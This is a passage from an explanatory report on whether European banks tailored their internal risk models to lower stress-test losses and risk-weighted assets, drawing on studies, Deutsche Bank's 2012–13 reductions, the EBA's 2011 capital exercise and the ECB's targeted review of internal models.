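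Kok also points out that the estimated models are not independent of the scenarios, which may be the more serious problem. Suppose the researchers slightly misjudge the invented bank's 2014 model and put its hypothetical loss at €3.0 billion instead of €2.7 billion. The scenario then seems to add €1.2 billion and the model change seems to remove €1.2 billion. Both figures are €0.3 billion too high because both are calculated from the same hypothetical loss. Such errors would make model changes appear to offset scenario changes even if no bank had tried to offset them.

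Errors could also help to explain why each set of models gives lower losses in its own year. An equation fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits other data. Projected losses also rise at an increasing rate as the economy gets worse, so errors in the hypothetical cases tend to inflate the total.

Estimation errors alone should produce an offset of no more than about 10% for every 10% that the scenario adds. The estimate of 14% is larger, but its margin of error easily includes 10%. Kok repeated the analysis with 85 euro area banks and found an offset of only about 6%, which estimation errors alone could have produced. Niepmann and Stebunovs got results similar to their original ones when they measured the model changes under the 2014 scenario instead, so their finding doesn't depend on one set of hypothetical losses. But those calculations also contain estimates with errors.

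To isolate changes in how strongly losses respond to the economy, Kok ran a version that ignored changes in α. He still found some offset with the original economic variables, but it disappeared with other sets of variables, and in two cases model changes significantly reinforced the effect of the scenario. The result is therefore sensitive to the choice of economic variables. However, this version leaves out one way a bank could game the test, since a bank can also reduce its projected losses by lowering α.

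Supervisors had already challenged the projections before they were published, and Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge that they can't separate the banks' own changes from those negotiated with supervisors. Kok ran four versions of the analysis on the banks' first submissions, which predate the supervisors' challenge. Model changes offset the scenario in all four, but the result was statistically significant in only two. One of two versions for 2016 to 2018 also showed a statistically significant offset, although a new accounting standard for loan losses makes those years hard to compare. Kok reads these results as support for the original finding. They make it unlikely that supervisors created the whole pattern, but using the first submissions doesn't remove the problem of shared errors.

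### How investors reacted

Share prices are a check less exposed to this problem, because a mistake in the researchers' equations shouldn't affect what investors pay for a bank's shares. Niepmann and Stebunovs took each bank's share price change over the first two trading days after the EBA released the 2016 results, removed the part that followed the wider market, and compared the rest with the estimated effect of model changes. Among 32 banks, a 10% reduction in losses due to model changes went with a share return about 0.2 percentage points higher.

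Niepmann and Stebunovs argue that investors expected these banks to face lower capital requirements and so pay larger dividends. They think news that the loans were safer should, if anything, have lowered share prices, because shareholders' losses are limited. This is doubtful because if borrowers are more likely to repay at the same interest rate, the loans are worth more to shareholders too.

Credit-default swaps help distinguish the two explanations. A swap pays out if the bank fails to repay its debt, and its price, called the spread, rises when investors think default is more likely. Safer loans should lower the spread, while less capital should raise it. Niepmann and Stebunovs report that spreads rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more, particularly where capital was low. This fits their view that investors expected these banks to hold less capital without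 a matching fall in risk.

But the swap evidence is weak. The relationship appears only when the effect is allowed to vary with the bank's capital, and even then it is not statistically significant by the usual standards. *The certification role of the EU-wide stress testing exercises in the stock market*, published by SUERF, found that banks with good results in the tests from 2014 to 2021 had higher share returns and less volatile share prices. That would be surprising if investors mainly saw good results as permission for a bank to take more risk.

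### How accurate were the models?

Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) developed the method of estimating banks' loss models in *Backtesting European Stress Tests* and used it to check the 2014 test against later losses. Because the adverse scenario had not occurred, they put actual growth, inflation and unemployment into their equations. The resulting predictions of banks' loan losses in 2014 and 2015 were neither too high nor too low on average, and they explained 43% of the deviations from the baseline projections in 2014 and 21% in 2015.

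Philippon and colleagues found no sign that the projections favoured large or government-owned banks. The projections were somewhat too optimistic in countries with weak banking systems, especially Italy. The 2011 test performed much worse. Since then, the ECB had taken a larger role in checking the results, and Europe had better means of rescuing a failing bank, which may make supervisors more willing to reveal bad news.

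These findings concern the models that banks used in 2014, so they are compatible with strategic changes in 2016. But Niepmann and Stebunovs ran a similar check on both sets of models, using economic data for 2013 to 2016. The 2016 models tracked differences in actual loan losses about as well as the 2014 models did. If banks had simply made their models worse, the 2016 models should have tracked these differences less well.

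The check can't rule out tailoring, though. The European economy experienced nothing like the adverse scenario in those years, so a model could predict actual losses well and still be too optimistic about a deep recession. The invented bank's old and new models predict the same losses when unemployment is steady, but their predictions differ by a third when it rises by four points.

### What supervisors' questions achieved

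Banks that run their own models must also explain them to supervisors. Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, used confidential data on these exchanges in 2016. Banks in the test later reduced their credit risk relative to other banks, and the reduction was larger where supervisors had questioned the bank more intensively. The reduction also depended on the bank having a strong risk management culture. Higher capital charges and the publication of results had no similar effect.

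In the preliminary results that Kok presented in his discussion, new defaults fell as well as estimated default probabilities. A fall in the estimates alone would be poor evidence of lower actual risk, since banks might have learned only to report lower figures, but defaults are harder to reduce by changing a model. Close questioning may therefore make a bank safer even if the bank has tailored its projections, and regulators would lose some of this benefit if they took over the modelling entirely.

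### Moving some of the modelling to supervisors

Niepmann and Stebunovs favour the American approach, in which banks can't adapt the model to their own circumstances. The EBA has moved only partly towards this approach. In its 2023 test, supervisors set parameters for projecting banks' fee income for the first time, according to the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2023). Banks still projected their own loan losses, within the EBA's guidelines. The ECB prepared its own credit-risk benchmarks for comparison (*2023 stress test of euro area banks*, 2023).

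Before that test, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *EBA eyes top-down stress test for credit risk* that the EBA wanted to go further and replace banks' projections of credit losses with its own formulas. Common formulas would stop banks from tailoring their loss models to the scenario, but they would also apply the same errors to every bank and give supervisors less reason to question how each bank models its loans.

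## Programmes to reduce risk-weighted assets after Basel III

Economists who study loan models and stress tests have to infer why banks changed their estimates, but in the years after the financial crisis, some banks told investors that they wanted lower risk-weighted assets (RWA). Basel III was about to raise capital requirements, and issuing new shares would have diluted existing shareholders.

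These RWA optimisation programmes combined very different measures. If a bank sells risky loans or buys protection against their default, its risk falls along with its RWA. If it adds missing records of the houses that secure some of its mortgages, its risk stays the same and the RWA figure becomes more accurate. If it replaces a model, or moves another portfolio from the standardised approach to its own models, its risk also stays the same, but whether the new figure is more accurate depends on the model.

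According to Euromoney, European banks' RWA fell at an annual rate of 8% after the end of 2010. Many banks had also reported falling RWA during the recession, so the economic recovery does not easily explain the decline. Simon Samuels, an analyst at Barclays Capital, was uneasy about banks that attributed the reductions to model changes and "data cleansing".

### Deutsche Bank's targets

Deutsche Bank was among the most weakly capitalised of Europe's large banks. At the end of 2011, its core Tier 1 ratio (the forerunner of the CET1 ratio) would have been below 6% under the full Basel III rules. The bank aimed to raise the ratio to 7.2% by the start of 2013 and to at least 8% by the end of March, and to cut risk-weighted assets by €90 billion between June 2012 and March 2013 (Deutsche Bank, 2012).

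Deutsche Bank cut the first €25 billion of risk-weighted assets in the third quarter of 2012 and put the net cost at €8 million of pre-tax income (Deutsche Bank, 2012). At a capital ratio of 8%, a cut of that size frees €2 billion of capital. Profits on some asset sales can offset losses on others, so the low net cost doesn't show that the bank relied on changes to its risk models.

Deutsche Bank cut risk-weighted assets (RWA) by another €55 billion in the fourth quarter, which raised its capital ratio to 8.0%. *Implementation of new strategy with significant impact on 2012 results* (Deutsche Bank, 2013) attributes the cut mainly to the sale and reduction of unwanted assets, along with "model and process enhancements", and compares the year's improvement to raising at least €8 billion of equity. At its annual press conference, Deutsche Bank (2013) raised its target for reducing RWA to at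 least €100 billion and still planned to pay a dividend.

The results release did not split the €55 billion by cause, and outsiders disagreed about how much came from model changes. Analysts at Credit Suisse estimated €41 billion, according to Fox Business' *Deutsche capital boost puts banks' models in spotlight*. The New York Times, as quoted by the research firm Finadium, attributed about a quarter of the reduction, or €14 billion, to models and 60% to disposals. Credit Suisse and the Times may have defined model changes differently, since a "process enhancement" such as better collateral data may or may not count as one.

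Deutsche Bank's RWA under Basel III were about 19% of its total assets, or roughly €380 billion. If model changes lowered RWA by €41 billion, the bank's capital ratio without them would have been about 7.2%, just enough to meet its original target for the start of 2013. If they lowered RWA by €14 billion, the ratio without them would have been about 7.7%.

JP Morgan analyst Kian Abouhossein took a view closer to Credit Suisse's. In City A.M.'s *Deutsche in the red as reforms cut into profits*, he attributed the unexpected improvement mainly to "low quality" model adjustments and portfolio optimisation rather than sales of old assets. He also expected the market to give the bank credit for the improvement. JP Morgan upgraded the stock, which rose on the day the bank reported a quarterly loss.

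By the end of March 2013, the reduction had reached €103 billion. On its first-quarter results call, Deutsche Bank (2013) attributed most of this to asset sales and hedging, and denied that it came mainly from model adjustments. Credit Suisse's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict that. If model adjustments contributed €41 billion in the fourth quarter and little in the other two quarters, they account for 40% of the nine-month total.

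Deutsche Bank's leverage, which ignores risk weights, did not improve in the fourth quarter. Its adjusted assets fell by €82 billion, but its equity also fell, so adjusted assets remained 21 times equity. The bank may still have reduced its risk, since selling its riskiest assets would make it safer even if that multiple stayed the same. Part of the fall in equity came from writing off €1.9 billion of goodwill and other intangible assets, which Basel III capital excludes.

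Stefan Krause, Deutsche Bank's finance chief, said the lower RWA resulted from a more "granular" analysis of the bank's assets, and he expected the models to withstand international regulators' comparisons of banks. Fox Business noted that Deutsche Bank drew more criticism than UBS, which had a lower risk-weight density, partly because Deutsche Bank had told investors more than the rules required about why its RWA fell.

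### What the 2011 capital exercise allowed

In October 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA) announced that large European banks would need a core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, up from 5%. The requirement included a buffer against losses on government bonds. Twenty-seven banks that had to submit plans had a combined shortfall of €76 billion.

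Banks had eight months to find capital, which gave them a reason to change their risk models, but the EBA restricted this option. Banks could count a reduction in RWA from a new or changed model only if they had already planned the change and their supervisor was already considering it. This ruled out changes that a bank devised to meet the new target.

The EBA's *Final report on the implementation of Capital Plans* (2012) puts the total improvement at €115.7 billion, well above the shortfall.

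| Source of the improvement | Share of the €115.7bn |
|---|---|
| Direct increases in capital | 72% |
| New advanced models | 7% |
| Changes to existing advanced models | 2% |
| Sales of assets | 6% |
| Reduced lending | 3% |
| Other reductions in RWA | 10% |

In its *Questions & Answers* on the exercise, the EBA responded to the suspicion that banks had reached the target by "tweaking" their RWA. It said that model changes made up only 9% of the total and that the supervisors were already considering them.

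Changes to risk models provided 9% of the total, or about €10 billion of capital. At a required ratio of 9%, that is equivalent to cutting RWA by roughly €116 billion, compared with cuts of €77 billion from asset sales and €43 billion from reduced lending. Model changes were therefore a minor source of capital but accounted for almost a third of the reduction in RWA.

The EBA's restriction makes it unlikely that the 9% requirement prompted most of these changes. Banks plan model roll-outs years ahead, and new models produced more than three-quarters of the gain. Regulators also intended some of the saving, since they had set requirements under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach slightly lower. But banks had known about Basel III since 2010 and could have planned with its higher requirements in mind.

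The EBA also relied on national supervisors to scrutinise the model changes and approve the plans. These supervisors may have wanted their own banks to pass.

The 9% probably leaves out some changes in measurement. For example, a few banks reduced their RWA by re-estimating the effect of the stricter trading rules in Basel 2.5, and the EBA counted this under other measures. The EBA did not examine the quality of the banks' assets, so its report contains no evidence on whether the new risk weights were too low.

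### Higher capital from smaller deductions

A bank can also raise its capital ratio through the numerator. The direct increases in capital in the table include €25.5 billion that came largely from smaller deductions rather than from new shares or retained profits. Regulators start from a bank's book equity, which is the equity in its published accounts, and deduct items that may be worth little in a crisis:

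capital ratio = (book equity − deductions) / RWA

The items deducted from a bank's book equity include goodwill, the amount the bank paid for another business above the value of that business's separate assets. They also include deferred tax assets, which reduce the bank's tax on future profits and are worth little if it makes none. A bank with book equity of 100, deductions of 30 and risk-weighted assets of 700 has a capital ratio of 10%. If deductions fall to 23, the ratio rises to 11%.

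A bank's risk models affect its regulatory capital as well as its risk-weighted assets. If expected losses under the IRB approach exceed the bank's provisions for them, it must deduct the difference from capital. For the €100 million corporate loan in the first section, halving the estimated probability of default lowers the capital minimum by €1.8 million. It also reduces expected losses by €225,000, and if provisions are below expected losses, regulatory capital rises by the same amount.

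Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, measured how much deductions contributed during the capital exercise. The EBA had selected the largest banks in each country until they covered at least half of the national banking sector. The paper compared 48 of these banks with 143 smaller European banks that faced no new requirement. The table splits the change in the average ratio into its three causes, in percentage points.

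| | Banks in the exercise | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio in 2010 | 9.86% | 11.43% |
| Change in book equity | +0.61 | +1.84 |
| Change in deductions | +0.80 | −0.32 |
| Change in RWA | +0.60 | −0.59 |
| Ratio in 2012 | 11.88% | 12.37% |

Smaller deductions raised the ratio more than additional equity or lower RWA did. Compared with other banks in the same country, banks in the exercise reduced their deductions by 11% of book equity. Banks with less capital at the start reduced them more, by about 4% of book equity for each percentage point by which their ratio was lower. Banks in the exercise and other banks showed no such gap in the two years before the exercise or the two years after it.

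Gropp and colleagues also divided book equity by RWA to get a ratio without any deductions. In their simplest comparison, the official ratio rose by 1.1 points more at banks in the exercise than at other banks. The ratio without deductions rose by 0.6 points more, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that without what they call capital inflation, weakly capitalised banks would not have improved materially.

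Two measures of risk support this conclusion, though not strongly. The price of insurance against default did not fall for banks in the exercise relative to other banks, but prices were available for only 11 of the other banks. Weakly capitalised banks in the exercise moved closer to insolvency on an accounting measure. Large banks could have become riskier for other reasons during a sovereign debt crisis, so this doesn't show that the capital they added was worthless.

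Some of the fall in deductions may not have raised capital. If the bank in the example writes off goodwill of 10, its book equity falls to 90 and its deductions to 20, but its capital remains 70. Gropp and colleagues' calculation would show a gain from deductions and an equal loss from book equity. They acknowledge that a write-off adds to capital only if it saves tax. This problem is probably largest in Italy, the only country they single out for a sharp fall in intangible assets relative to equity at banks in the exercise.

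### Help from national authorities

Italian and Portuguese banks reduced deductions far more than banks elsewhere. When Gropp and colleagues separated these two countries from the rest, the average effect for the remaining banks fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant once the study controlled for bank characteristics. Weakly capitalised banks in the other countries still reduced their deductions more than stronger ones.

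Changes in national law explain part of the difference. In July 2011, Italy changed the tax treatment of goodwill, which raised the capital ratio of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo by 0.52 percentage points. In December, it allowed banks to convert deferred tax assets into government-guaranteed tax credits, so banks no longer had to deduct them from capital. The guarantee soon covered about 60% of these assets at the Italian banks in the exercise. Italy, Portugal and Slovenia also supported banks by underwriting hybrid securities, which counted as regulatory capital but not as book equity.

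Gropp and colleagues describe these measures as forbearance, meaning that authorities were lenient so that their banks could pass. But the measures did more than change how banks calculated the ratio. A guaranteed tax credit is worth more to a failing bank than an ordinary deferred tax asset, and hybrid securities bring in money that can absorb losses. In these cases, the state took on some of the bank's risk, whereas a model change that lowers RWA transfers no risk.

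Deductions fell more in countries whose supervisors had greater powers and in countries where more banks expected to tighten lending. Gropp and colleagues suggest that authorities used their discretion to prevent a credit squeeze. They found no sign that approaching elections affected deductions or that supervisors favoured each country's largest bank. They warn against reading these links as causal because the sample covers only 18 countries. Böhnke and colleagues found that risk-weight density fell less at banks in two countries with powerful supervisors, so strong powers don't reliably predict leniency or strictness.

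The study is about deductions rather than risk models, but it helps to explain how supervisors might treat a request for a new model. A national authority that changes its tax law to help banks reach a ratio may also approve an optimistic model. Colliard's later theory describes this situation, with a national supervisor that tolerates biased models because it disagrees with the international rules.

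### The line for model updates

In early 2013, banks did not have to disclose why their RWA had changed. The Basel Committee's disclosure rules have since required banks to publish a quarterly RWA flow statement for loans under the IRB approach. Deutsche Bank's *Pillar 3 Report as of December 31, 2023* notes that the Capital Requirements Regulation gives these rules legal force in the EU. The statement starts with RWA at the end of the previous quarter and sorts the changes since then by cause. The figures below are for an invented bank.

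| Line | RWA |
|---|---|
| End of previous quarter | €200bn |
| Asset size | +€3bn |
| Asset quality | −€2bn |
| Model updates | −€1bn |
| Methodology and policy | €0bn |
| Acquisitions and disposals | −€4bn |
| Foreign exchange movements | +€1bn |
| Other | €0bn |
| End of quarter | €197bn |

Asset size covers ordinary growth in lending and the repayment of loans. Asset quality covers changes in borrowers' risk, such as a company moving to a better rating grade. Methodology and policy covers changes in the rules. Model updates covers new models, fixes to existing ones and changes in which loans the models cover.

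The statement shows how much of the fall in risk-weighted assets came from new models, which analysts argued about in Deutsche Bank's case. New models account for €1 billion of the invented bank's €3 billion fall. At a capital ratio of 10%, they freed €100 million of capital.

But the €1 billion is a net figure. The bank may have made one small adjustment, or introduced models that cut RWA by €9 billion in the same quarter that its supervisor ordered a correction adding €8 billion. In the second case, the bank pursued a large reduction in RWA, but the statement shows only a small one. Sizova's figures for trading models have the same limitation because they rely on similar quarterly breakdowns.

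According to the Risk.net article *Deutsche takes €17.7bn RWA add-on in final Trim hit*, changes that the European Central Bank ordered to Deutsche Bank's models added €17.7 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets in a single quarter. A reader who saw only an increase of that size under model updates might think the bank had chosen to be more cautious. The order concerned the models then in use, so it is not direct evidence about the changes the bank made in 2012.

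A published explanation of a fall in RWAs may not show how much of it came from model changes. Another Risk.net article, *Deutsche's op RWAs fall 7% in Q3*, reports that Deutsche Bank's RWAs for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and lawsuits, fell from €84.2 billion to €78.5 billion in one quarter. Winding down unwanted businesses accounted for €3.2 billion of the fall. The remaining €2.5 billion is the net effect of the bank's model refinements and all other changes.

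Moving loans to a new model can appear as an increase in RWA in the flow statement, even when it lowers the bank's total. Suppose a bank moves loans with RWA of €20 billion from the standardised approach to a new model, which gives them RWA of €14 billion. The bank's total falls by €6 billion. But the flow statement covers only IRB loans, so it shows an addition of €14 billion. To find the saving, a reader would also need the loans' RWA under the standardised approach.

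Some changes in measurement do not appear under model changes in banks' reports. If loan officers leave out bad news about a borrower, as Behn and colleagues suggested may have happened in Germany, the resulting reduction in risk-weighted assets appears under asset quality, as if the borrower had become safer.

### When a lower risk weight is correct

Banks have a reasonable defence of these programmes. A risk weight that is too high wastes capital and discourages safe lending, and banks should correct such errors when they find them. Suppose the mortgages with unrecorded collateral amount to €10 billion and have a probability of default of 1%. If entering the collateral lowers the loss given default from 45% to 25%, RWA fall from €5.6 billion to €3.1 billion, and the new figure is more accurate.

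Announced targets are evidence that a bank intended to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA), but not that it understated its risk. Deutsche Bank publicly set out to reduce RWA and said that better models would be one way to do so. A model it adopted for this reason could still have been more accurate than the one it replaced. Checking this would require comparing the new model's estimates with later defaults and losses on the same loans. Neither Deutsche Bank's announcements nor the EBA's report includes that comparison.

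Even so, a programme that makes only accurate corrections can leave total RWA too low. A hypothetical bank has 100 portfolios, each with true RWA of €1 billion. Its models overstate RWA by 10% in half of them and understate it by 10% in the other half, so the total is correct at €100 billion. Managers then ask staff to find reductions. The staff correct all 50 overstatements, and the supervisor rightly approves each change. The total falls to €95 billion, which is 5% too low, because nobody had a reason to look for the other 50 errors.

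## What comparisons between banks and supervisors' inspections found

Supervisors can find errors that banks have little reason to look for by comparing many banks' estimates of the same risk, or by sending inspectors into a bank to examine a model's data and calculations.

### Different banks, same risk

In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks for their risk estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies. The differences between the estimates could move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though most banks stayed within one point. The borrowers were the same, so safer assets can't explain the spread. But borrowers of this kind rarely default, so there is little data on them and honest analysts could easily disagree about their risk.

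Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk that US banks reported for the same syndicated loan, in which several banks lend to one borrower under a single contract. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk, as they did in the German data of Behn and colleagues. Honest disagreement shouldn't depend on how much capital a bank has. Weakly capitalised banks may be worse at modelling, but poor modelling alone should also produce many estimates that are too high.

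The European Banking Authority (EBA) now compares banks' estimates every year. Its *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 99 banks and uses data for the end of 2024. The table shows banks' average estimates under the advanced internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, leaving out the lowest and highest tenth of banks.

| Type of loan | Probability of default (PD) | Loss given default (LGD) |
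|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 0.38% to 2.42% | 21% to 45% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 1.01% to 3.67% | 14% to 42% |
| Home loans | 0.37% to 1.40% | 10% to 29% |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | 0.42% to 3.70% | 33% to 79% |

These banks lend to different borrowers, so part of the spread reflects real differences in risk. To see how much, the EBA sorted the banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. PDs were generally higher in the groups with higher default rates, but the groups' PDs overlapped so much that differences in default rates can't explain the whole spread.

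The EBA found that the amount of collateral securing company loans explained only 15% of the variation in LGD between banks. Even where the loans were less than 2.5 times the value of the collateral, average LGDs ranged from 10% to 40%. Capital is proportional to LGD, so for a loan with the same PD, a bank using an LGD of 40% needs four times as much capital as a bank using 10%.

In a constant sample of 40 banks, the band that contained nearly all the average PDs for company loans narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of the banks hardly moved, so the narrowing came from the outliers. The spread in LGDs shows no clear trend.

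The EBA also asked supervisors to judge the estimates of 87 banks. Supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they found 10% to 13% of the estimates unjustifiably low, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Either strategic modelling or carelessness would produce this imbalance. A breakdown by the banks' capital would help distinguish the two, but the EBA does not provide one.

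### Two estimates at the same bank

Banks also estimate probabilities of default (PDs) for their published accounts, partly to determine how much to set aside for future losses. The EBA found that these accounting PDs were usually lower than the regulatory PDs. At the median bank, the accounting PD was 81% of the regulatory PD for company loans and 63% for home loans. The accounting PD was higher in only about a quarter of cases. It might have been higher more often if banks kept an optimistic model for the supervisor and a realistic one for themselves.

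A regulatory PD can be higher than the accounting PD and still be too low. Regulatory PDs must include a safety margin and respect a minimum, and they should reflect a long-run average, whereas accounting PDs follow current conditions more closely. Higher accounting PDs also reduce reported profits, so banks have a reason to keep both figures down. The interest rates that Behn and colleagues studied are better evidence of how risky a bank believes its loans are, because a bank that charges too little for risk loses money.

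### Inspectors in 65 banks

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which had recently taken over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, began a systematic review of their models. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. These banks held more than 85% of the assets of all banks the ECB directly supervised.

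The inspectors collected each bank's data, ran standard tests and interviewed the staff who used the model. A colleague from the ECB or another country's authority then usually checked the draft report, which made it harder for a national supervisor to protect its own banks. The review found more than 5,800 deficiencies, called findings, that the banks had to fix. The ECB grades findings from F1 to F4 by their actual or potential impact, and about 30% fell into the two most serious grades.

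Many errors were in ordinary arithmetic. The ECB illustrates one with a portfolio that grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its annual default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven annual rates, which gives a PD of 3.1%. In several investigations, inspectors found that the bank had instead divided all defaults by all borrowers. That gives 2.7%, because it puts more weight on the later years, which had more borrowers and lower default rates. The same mistake would make the PD too high if default rates had risen as the portfolio grew, so it may well be honest, although a bank that tries both methods can see which one gives the lower capital requirement.

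The choice of years matters even more. In another of the ECB's invented examples, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% for 2013 to 2017, because the shorter period leaves out the financial crisis. The law requires at least five years of data, and the period must also contain enough bad years. Most banks did not lower their PDs this way. In the ECB's analysis of 79 investigations of models for households and smaller companies, 90% of the cases included data from 2009 and 70% included data from 2008.

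LGD estimates had more serious problems than PD estimates. Among models for households and smaller companies, 95% of the investigations that examined LGD produced at least one high-severity finding on it, compared with 67% for PD. For example, about a third of the LGD models had no method for handling borrowers who default more than once. Suppose a borrower defaults, resumes payments, and defaults again four months later, when the bank loses 40% of the loan. If the bank counts these as two separate defaults, it records losses of 0% and 40%, so the average LGD is 20% instead of 40%.

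Counting an extra default might also raise the PD, but this would not cancel the saving, because risk weights respond less to PD than to LGD.

The results for trading models were not much better. About 60% of the investigations of market-risk models led to at least one high-severity finding on how banks calculated value-at-risk (VaR), including VaR for a period of market stress.

### What the €275 billion contains

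The ECB had issued or was preparing 253 decisions as a result of the investigations. Of these, 74% contained at least one limitation, which is an order that restricts a model or raises its results until the bank has fixed a deficiency. A limitation might require the bank to multiply all its PDs by 1.15. The ECB also approved a material model change in 30% of the decisions.

The ECB estimated that the limitations and approved model changes would together raise risk-weighted assets (RWA) under the inspected models by 12%, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion, and lower the banks' combined CET1 ratio by 0.60 percentage points. Models for specialised lending and for loans to larger companies and financial institutions accounted for 0.39 points of this fall, models for households and smaller companies for 0.17, and models for trading and counterparty risk for 0.04.

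The total does not show how much of the increase came from limitations, because it also includes the effects of approved model changes, which can raise or lower RWA. Suppose a bank with RWA of €100 billion asks to introduce a new model that gives €85 billion. The supervisor approves the model but imposes a limitation that adds €10 billion. RWA end at €95 billion, so the case enters the total as a reduction of €5 billion, although the supervisor found the new model's result €10 billion too low. If the new model had given €105 billion before the limitation, the case would enter as an increase of €15 billion, of which the bank itself had proposed €5 billion.

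Beyer and Kund (2026), in *Severity over quantity*, make this separation for a different but overlapping set of inspections. They used confidential ECB files on 267 inspections of credit models between 2014 and 2020, all of which ended in a limitation, and counted only the RWA that the limitation added. Banks had to hold extra CET1 capital in the double-digit billions of euros. At a capital ratio of 10%, even the lowest double-digit figure, €10 billion, corresponds to €100 billion of RWA. Limitations alone therefore added a large amount of RWA, but their exact share of the €275 billion can't be calculated from these figures.

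Some limitations also reflect uncertainty about a bank's estimates more than error in them. Where a bank had too little data to estimate LGD reliably, the ECB often required an LGD at least as high as the value prescribed under the foundation version of IRB, typically 45% for an unsecured loan. For example, if a bank estimates an LGD of 30% for a loan to a large company with a PD of 0.5%, the floor raises the risk weight from 46% to 70%. If the true LGD is 35%, the bank had understated its requirement by a seventh, but the limitation raises it by half. The ECB used such floors in 36% of its decisions on models for loans that rarely default, and models for these loans produced most of the fall in capital ratios.

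Where inspectors could measure the shortfall, the corrections were usually smaller than Behn and colleagues' findings would imply. Almost 65% of the multipliers on probabilities of default (PDs) were between 1.1 and 1.2, so the original PDs were 9% to 17% too low. Behn and colleagues had found PDs 22% to 29% lower when capital depended on them, which would need a multiplier of about 1.3 to 1.4. The figures cover different banks and years, and many German models had changed by the time the inspectors arrived.

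The average of 12% also applies only to the models that the ECB inspected. The ECB reviewed almost all trading models, but it chose credit models partly for their size and partly because banks' own checks, earlier comparisons or supervisors' judgement had raised doubts about them, so the remaining credit models may have been more accurate. The effects also varied widely. RWA rose by 10% in the median investigation but by 26% on average, because a few very large corrections pulled up the mean.

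### How banks managed model changes

The ECB separately reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models. It identified 639 departures from its expectations, 89 of which concerned the management of model changes. It also raised 45 formal findings for breaches of the rules, seven of which concerned model changes.

Some banks had no formal process for classifying model changes consistently. A material change needs the supervisor's approval before the bank can use it, so a bank that wrongly labels one as minor can avoid this check. A bank without clear criteria could do so by accident. Most banks also had no proper procedure for re-rating borrowers after a material change. Until a bank has done this, some borrowers may have ratings from the new model and others from the old one, which makes the effect of the change hard to measure.

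Inspectors found weaknesses in banks' internal checks for bad models. In several cases, senior managers had not approved all the relevant features of a rating system or changes to it. Internal validators, the staff who test models that others have built, often lacked adequate tests or clear thresholds for failure. At some banks, validators weren't independent enough of the rest of the organisation.

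Most banks also failed to properly monitor the loans they had permission to leave permanently under the standardised approach. This permission gives a bank another way to save capital, because it can use its own models where they produce lower risk weights and keep the regulator's weights where those are lower. The ECB did not accuse banks of doing this. It thought governance affected RWA less than modelling choices did, but it could not demonstrate that.

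These findings show that a model change made to lower reported risk or capital could have passed many banks' internal checks with little resistance, but they don't show that this happened. They also make honest errors more likely, since weak checks miss those too.

### Why a few severe findings account for the add-ons

Beyer and Kund investigated whether add-ons, the RWA that limitations add, grow with the number of deficiencies in a bank's models or with their seriousness. They followed 50 banks over 24 quarters and compared each bank's unresolved findings with its add-on as a share of total assets. Only findings of the highest of the four grades, F4, had a statistically significant effect. Each additional F4 finding was associated with an increase in the add-on of about 0.05% of total assets, or €250 million of RWA at a bank with €500 billion in assets.

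Part of this result follows from how the ECB grades findings. A deficiency gets a high grade partly because it could have a large effect on the capital requirement, so severe findings should go with large add-ons almost by definition. It is more informative that lower-graded findings had no effect, because this suggests that the total of 5,800 findings in the ECB's review is a poor guide to how much risk banks had understated. Thousands of those findings probably had little effect on capital.

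Beyer and Kund trace the severe findings mainly to breaches of the rules on data, such as using incomplete or erroneous records to estimate a model. Banks with at least one such breach had add-ons that were larger by about 0.6% of total assets, a considerable effect given that the average add-on was 1%. But findings on data were only modestly more severe than others. About 8.4% of them received the highest severity grade, compared with 5.7% of other findings. The effect on add-ons was also not statistically significant in one stricter version of the test.

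Bad data suggest carelessness more than strategy, because missing records don't necessarily make loans look safer. A bank that wanted a low estimate would do better with good data and a favourable method. However, a bank can repair records selectively, adding missing collateral at once and leaving missing defaults for later.

Beyer and Kund found that banks with more CET1 capital above their minimum received larger add-ons, which conflicts with the studies of individual loans. Each extra percentage point of capital above the minimum was associated with an add-on larger by about 0.13% of total assets. If weakly capitalised banks understate risk most, as those studies suggest, they should have received the largest add-ons.

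Beyer and Kund suggest this may be because understated risk makes a bank look well capitalised. Suppose two banks each have €10 billion of capital and true RWA of €100 billion. The first reports RWA of €100 billion, a ratio of 10%. The second reports €80 billion, a ratio of 12.5%, until inspectors find the missing €20 billion. The second bank then receives the larger add-on, though it never had more capital. Begley and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of trading risk by measuring capital against total assets. Beyer and Kund compared add-ons with the previous quarter's capital, which doesn't solve the problem because a bank's models usually understate risk for years before an inspection.

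They also consider other explanations. Banks with riskier loans may have better models because they have more defaults to learn from, and inspectors use judgement, which may vary from case to case. The add-ons therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction that banks understate risk more when capital is scarce.

The ECB rarely punished banks as well as correcting them. Its sanctions for all offences totalled €44.3 million by the end of 2020. A limitation restores the missing capital from the day it takes effect, but the bank keeps whatever it gained before then. By Sizova's condition, that is too weak a deterrent, although an inspection also takes up staff time and may reduce the bank's credibility with supervisors.

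### Models that pass a statistical test

Inspectors concentrate on problems, so their results are little help in estimating how many models work. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) tested EU banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) without visiting the banks. They used data banks reported to the EBA between 2017 and 2024 on loans to small and medium-sized companies. For each rating grade at each bank, they compared the PD with the share of borrowers that defaulted.

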